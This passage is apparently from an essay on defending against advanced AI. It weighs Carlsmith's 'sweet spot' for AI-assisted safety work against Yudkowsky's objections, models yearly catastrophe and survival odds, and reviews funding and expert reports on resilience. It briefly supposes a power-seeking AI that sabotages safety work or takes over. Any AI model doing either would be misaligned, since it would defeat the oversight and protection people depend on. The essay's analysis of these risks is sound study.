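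Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity. Such a period could exist even if Yudkowsky is right that there are no weak pivotal acts, because Carlsmith does not require a single AI or action to end the danger. Many could do so together, in what he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

Hardening can widen the sweet spot by raising *d*. If AI would take six months to get from *u* to *d*, and better defences raised *d* enough to add another six months, defenders would have a year. If AI research also doubled in speed, they would be back to six months. Carlsmith suggests that the sweet spot may be the best time for a pause, because capable AIs could then do safety work during the pause. But he is uneasy about this, because companies that race ahead and promise to stop at the last moment may not stop.

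He considers three objections especially serious. People may be unable to tell whether an AI has done good safety work. A power-seeking AI may sabotage that work while helping with everything else. And any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. For software, a proof checker makes it easier to detect bad work and harder to commit sabotage, but it does little to reduce the danger of takeover.

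Carlsmith also worries that AI will learn to automate AI research well before it becomes useful for safety. The timing has been better for software proofs, which AI learned to write while it was still unable to destroy the world. AI has not yet had comparable success in modeling power grids or the human body.

One reader of the essay objected that survival depends on every developer being safe, while the simple version of Carlsmith's model covers only one developer. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications deliberately. The objection is stronger against alignment research than against hardening, because a secure power station is protected against AI built by careless developers as well as careful ones.

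### What a partial defence buys

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of surviving five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If defences halve the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the chance of surviving rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. For eight billion people, that gain of 26 percentage points is worth about two billion lives in expectation.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that the gain shrinks if the danger continues:

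| Yearly risk | Survival after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% throughout | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 10% for three years, then 20% | 47% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 10% throughout | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 10% for five years, then none | 59% | 59% | 59% |

In the second row, AI outgrows the defences after three years. In the last row, something such as an international agreement or a reliable method of alignment ends the acute risk period.

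Yudkowsky answers proposals of this kind by arguing that a delay postpones the deadline but does not remove it. He would expect the yearly risk to rise as more developers caught up. If it rose in equal steps from 10 per cent in the first year to 50 per cent in the fifth, the chance of surviving all five years would be about 15 per cent. Defences that halved each year's risk would raise this to 44 per cent. But if the underlying risk kept climbing at the same rate, the chance of surviving ten years would be only about 3 per cent, even with the defences.

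He is right that defence of this strength cannot replace an end to the danger. It can make it more likely that people are still alive when the end comes. Let *p* be the yearly chance of catastrophe and *q* the chance, in any year without a catastrophe, that something ends the danger for good. The chance *V* that humanity comes through satisfies

*V* = (1 − *p*) × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *V*],

because people must first survive the year, after which either the danger ends or they face the same situation again. Solving for *V* gives

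*V* = (1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

| | *q* = 4% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 20% | 14% | 29% | 44% |
| *p* = 10% | 26% | 47% | 64% |

If each year carries a 20 per cent risk and a 10 per cent chance of ending that risk, halving the risk helps about as much as doubling the chance of ending it. Doing both helps much more than doing either alone. Some technologies might contribute to both. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin points out that much of the secure hardware needed for defence would also help governments verify a treaty on AI chips.

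If *q* is zero, *V* is also zero for any constant *p*, however small. This is the strongest reason to judge defensive projects partly by whether they make a lasting solution more likely. Yudkowsky would add that defences may barely change *p* once the attacker is a superintelligence, in which case they could not achieve the second row of the table.

### How defensive work could backfire

Defences might make people less worried than they should be. Carlsmith lists complacency among the possible costs of using AI for safety, along with the dangers of giving companies cover for reckless development and distracting people from restraining it. In the model above, suppose hardening halves the yearly risk to 10 per cent, but governments feel safe enough to stop negotiating, and the chance of ending the danger, *q*, falls from 10 to 4 per cent. Humanity's chance of coming through falls from 29 to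 26 per cent, even though every defence works. Hardening would still be worthwhile if *q* stayed above about 4.4 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would, since an attack that a defence narrowly stopped might also frighten governments into acting.

Secure software also protects bad actors, so a verified operating system would defend a rogue developer's data centre as well as a hospital's computers. Carlsmith notes that this could weaken "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects. The milder versions rely on cyberattacks, which hardening would make more difficult. MIRI's proposed agreement has the same problem, because it allows narrowly targeted cyber operations against violators as a last resort. If those failed, governments would have to choose between military force and letting the project continue.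 This drawback seems smaller than the benefit of protecting everyone else, since governments can still cut off the power and chip deliveries that large data centres need.

Preparing a defence can even provoke an attack. Peterson and colleagues imagined a network of machines that would detect and stop hostile nanotechnology. Engineers could design it years before anyone could build it, but the first country able to build it might be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. Peterson and colleagues saw no simple answer to this. Verified firewalls are much less likely to cause this problem, because installing them does little to help a country attack.

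Defensive projects may also speed up AI development. ARIA wants companies to train frontier models on its proof tools, and Dalrymple says the companies are eager for new, challenging tasks. That training might make the models better at designing their successors.

A rough calculation can estimate how large this effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of the defences. Suppose they have reduced the risk from 20 to 10 per cent a year, and that the risk depends on how much AI advances rather than on how many months pass. If AI then advanced 1.5 times as fast, five calendar years would contain 7.5 years of progress, and the chance of surviving them would be 0.9^7.5, or about 45 per cent. This is lower than the 59 per cent chance without the speed-up, but higher than the 33 per cent chance without the defences. AI would have to advance about 2.1 times as fast to cancel the whole benefit.

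ARIA's tools are very unlikely to do that. AI companies were already training models to write proofs, and they would presumably continue without ARIA. However, the calculation assumes that the defences would work equally well if AI progressed faster. If they take years to install, as verified firewalls at thousands of utilities would, even a modest acceleration could let attackers arrive before the defences are in place.

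### Who pays for defence

Public and private funders have begun to pay for AI-assisted defence, mostly to protect software. Four examples give an idea of the scale:

| Funder | Commitment | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA | £59 million for *Safeguarded AI*, including £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects | No published results from the eight projects |
| DARPA | $8.5 million in prizes at the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge | AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real ones |
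| Anthropic | Up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing | Participating companies more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, with no clear fall in successful attacks |
| Buterin | 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, for open and verifiable software, hardware and biotechnology | Too early to judge, since he plans to spend it over several years |

Most of this money goes to finding and fixing flaws, and ARIA is the main funder in the table that prioritizes proof. Automated repair has become cheap, at about $150 per task in DARPA's contest. The Anthropic figure is the hardest to compare with the others because it counts the company's own product at list price.

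The four funders' commitments come to roughly $230 million. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, expect AI investment this year to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, or at least about $500 billion. The commitments are less than 0.1 per cent of that, though the true share for defensive projects is higher because the table omits many of them. Gartner forecast that organisations would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, mostly on conventional products and services. Lack of money for security in general is therefore not the main problem, but, as Peterson and colleagues warned, very little of that money reaches methods that would remove whole classes of attack.

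Defensive tools often benefit people who don't pay for them. Nielsen noted that Buterin's 2023 essay did not specify how markets would have to change for companies to build the right technologies. Buterin's 2025 essay offers two answers, liability and "deep funding". Deep funding is meant for projects such as the little-known software libraries that thousands of programs rely on. People are bad at valuing such things directly. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Jurors would therefore answer only narrower questions, such as which of two libraries contributed more to a particular program. Competing AI models would estimate the answers for every other pair, and the estimates from the models that best matched the jurors would determine how the money is divided. This could direct funds to the libraries most worth verifying, but somebody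 would still have to donate the money.

### Resilience in expert reports

Expert advice has shifted towards resilience faster than funding has. The Singapore Consensus drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes. Its 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the consensus is meant to complement, also covers resilience.

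Defensive technology is still valuable, in large part because of models that anyone can download. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are three to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability measured, and users can remove their safeguards. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have less than a year before people can use that ability without restrictions. Recommended preparations include AI tools that favour defenders, faster patching of critical infrastructure, worldwide screening of DNA orders and shared reporting of serious incidents.

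The consensus is about what to study, and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank the topics. It does not present resilience as a way to survive a superintelligence. It argues for starting now because societies learn to withstand disruption through practice but get few chances to practise. Dealing with the cyberattacks that became possible after Claude Mythos Preview should teach defenders how to handle the next generation of models, provided each generation leaves them able to try again.
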